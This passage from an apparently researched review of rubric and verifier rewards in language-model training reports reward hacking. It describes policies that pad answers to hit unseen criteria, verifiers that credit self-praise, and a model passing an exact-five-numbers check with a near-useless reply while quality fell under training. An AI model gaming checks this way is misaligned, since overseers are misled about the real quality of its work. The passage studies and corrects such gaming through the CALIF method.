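In some early runs with the grounding reward, answers got shorter so quickly that Wang and colleagues added a penalty for any answer too short to judge. They favour the last mixture, which adds a small bonus for beating the starting model's answer in a direct comparison, because only that mixture also improved results on other tasks for both models. However, the trade-off between grounding and coverage is not always steep. With the DeepSeek model, the simple half-and-half mixture kept nearly all of the gain in grounding and almost tripled the coverage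 of the grounding-only policy.

These results support the first half of the Scale AI explanation, that rewarding answers for what they include makes them longer and adds claims. They don't show whether longer answers are worse overall. With the rubric-only reward, Qwen3-4B's win rate on creative-writing prompts rose from 20.8% to 37.6%, so judges in that test preferred its answers more often after it had learned to include more.

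### Do policies game format constraints in the same way?

Unlike these medical criteria, format constraints are stated in the prompt. When a policy answers a medical question without seeing the rubric, including many facts makes it more likely to cover the ones the rubric rewards. That reason for padding disappears when the prompt specifies the criteria, such as three bullets without commas.

Verifiers could still make some of these errors on format rules, such as crediting a criterion that combines two rules when the answer follows only one. They are less likely to infer a missing bullet from context than a missing medical claim, but an answer's wording can still lead them to give undeserved credit, as self-praise did in RIFL's early runs before He and colleagues added criteria against it. Such errors are less likely when a program does part of the check, as in Yu and colleagues' method,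 where a model extracts the relevant value and a program then checks it.

The pressure towards longer answers matters most when a rubric combines a length limit with many demands for content. In the strong-verifier medical run, the share of prohibitions met, such as not inventing eligibility rules, fell from 59.4% to 53.0%. These prohibitions concern content, so they are only loosely comparable to a ban on commas. Rubric training doesn't always make answers longer. Rao and Callison-Burch's best AdvancedIF policy wrote answers a third shorter, and Mehta and colleagues' policy learned to keep to a three-sentence limit.

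The closest direct test uses programs, not a judged rubric, to check constraints. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured whether answers to IFBench prompts met the constraints and how well they answered the underlying request. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers. It replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passed the check but scored 2 out of 10 for quality. Its answer to the same request without the constraint scored 9.33.

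Training on the checks made this worse. Across five set-ups with policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, average constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Results also worsened on judged rubrics, where Qwen3-1.7B's share of perfect answers to AdvancedIF's single requests fell from 18.1% to 12.4%. Because their reward gave no credit for a useful reply, these policies behaved more like the ones trained on strict grounding than like the medical ones that padded their answers.

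Yoon and colleagues propose a correction called CALIF, which measures how likely the answer would be if the prompt contained the request but not the constraints. CALIF sets two reference points in advance, using the starting model's own answers with and without the constraints. An answer whose likelihood falls between these points gets a small bonus if it passes any check. An answer above the upper point gets no bonus, because repeated phrases can make text very predictable without making it better.

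With CALIF, average quality stayed at 4.59, but constraint satisfaction reached only 34.6%, so the correction lost more than half of the gain. On prompts where training turned a failed check into a passed one, quality fell by 0.28 points with CALIF and by 2.05 without it. An answer can therefore meet a constraint without losing much quality, although CALIF may have solved mainly the easier prompts.

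No published study appears to have run this test with a language model judging the format rules. The exploitation rate would be a good measure for such a test, because programs could replace the panel of frontier judges and count exactly how many newly credited rules the answers break.
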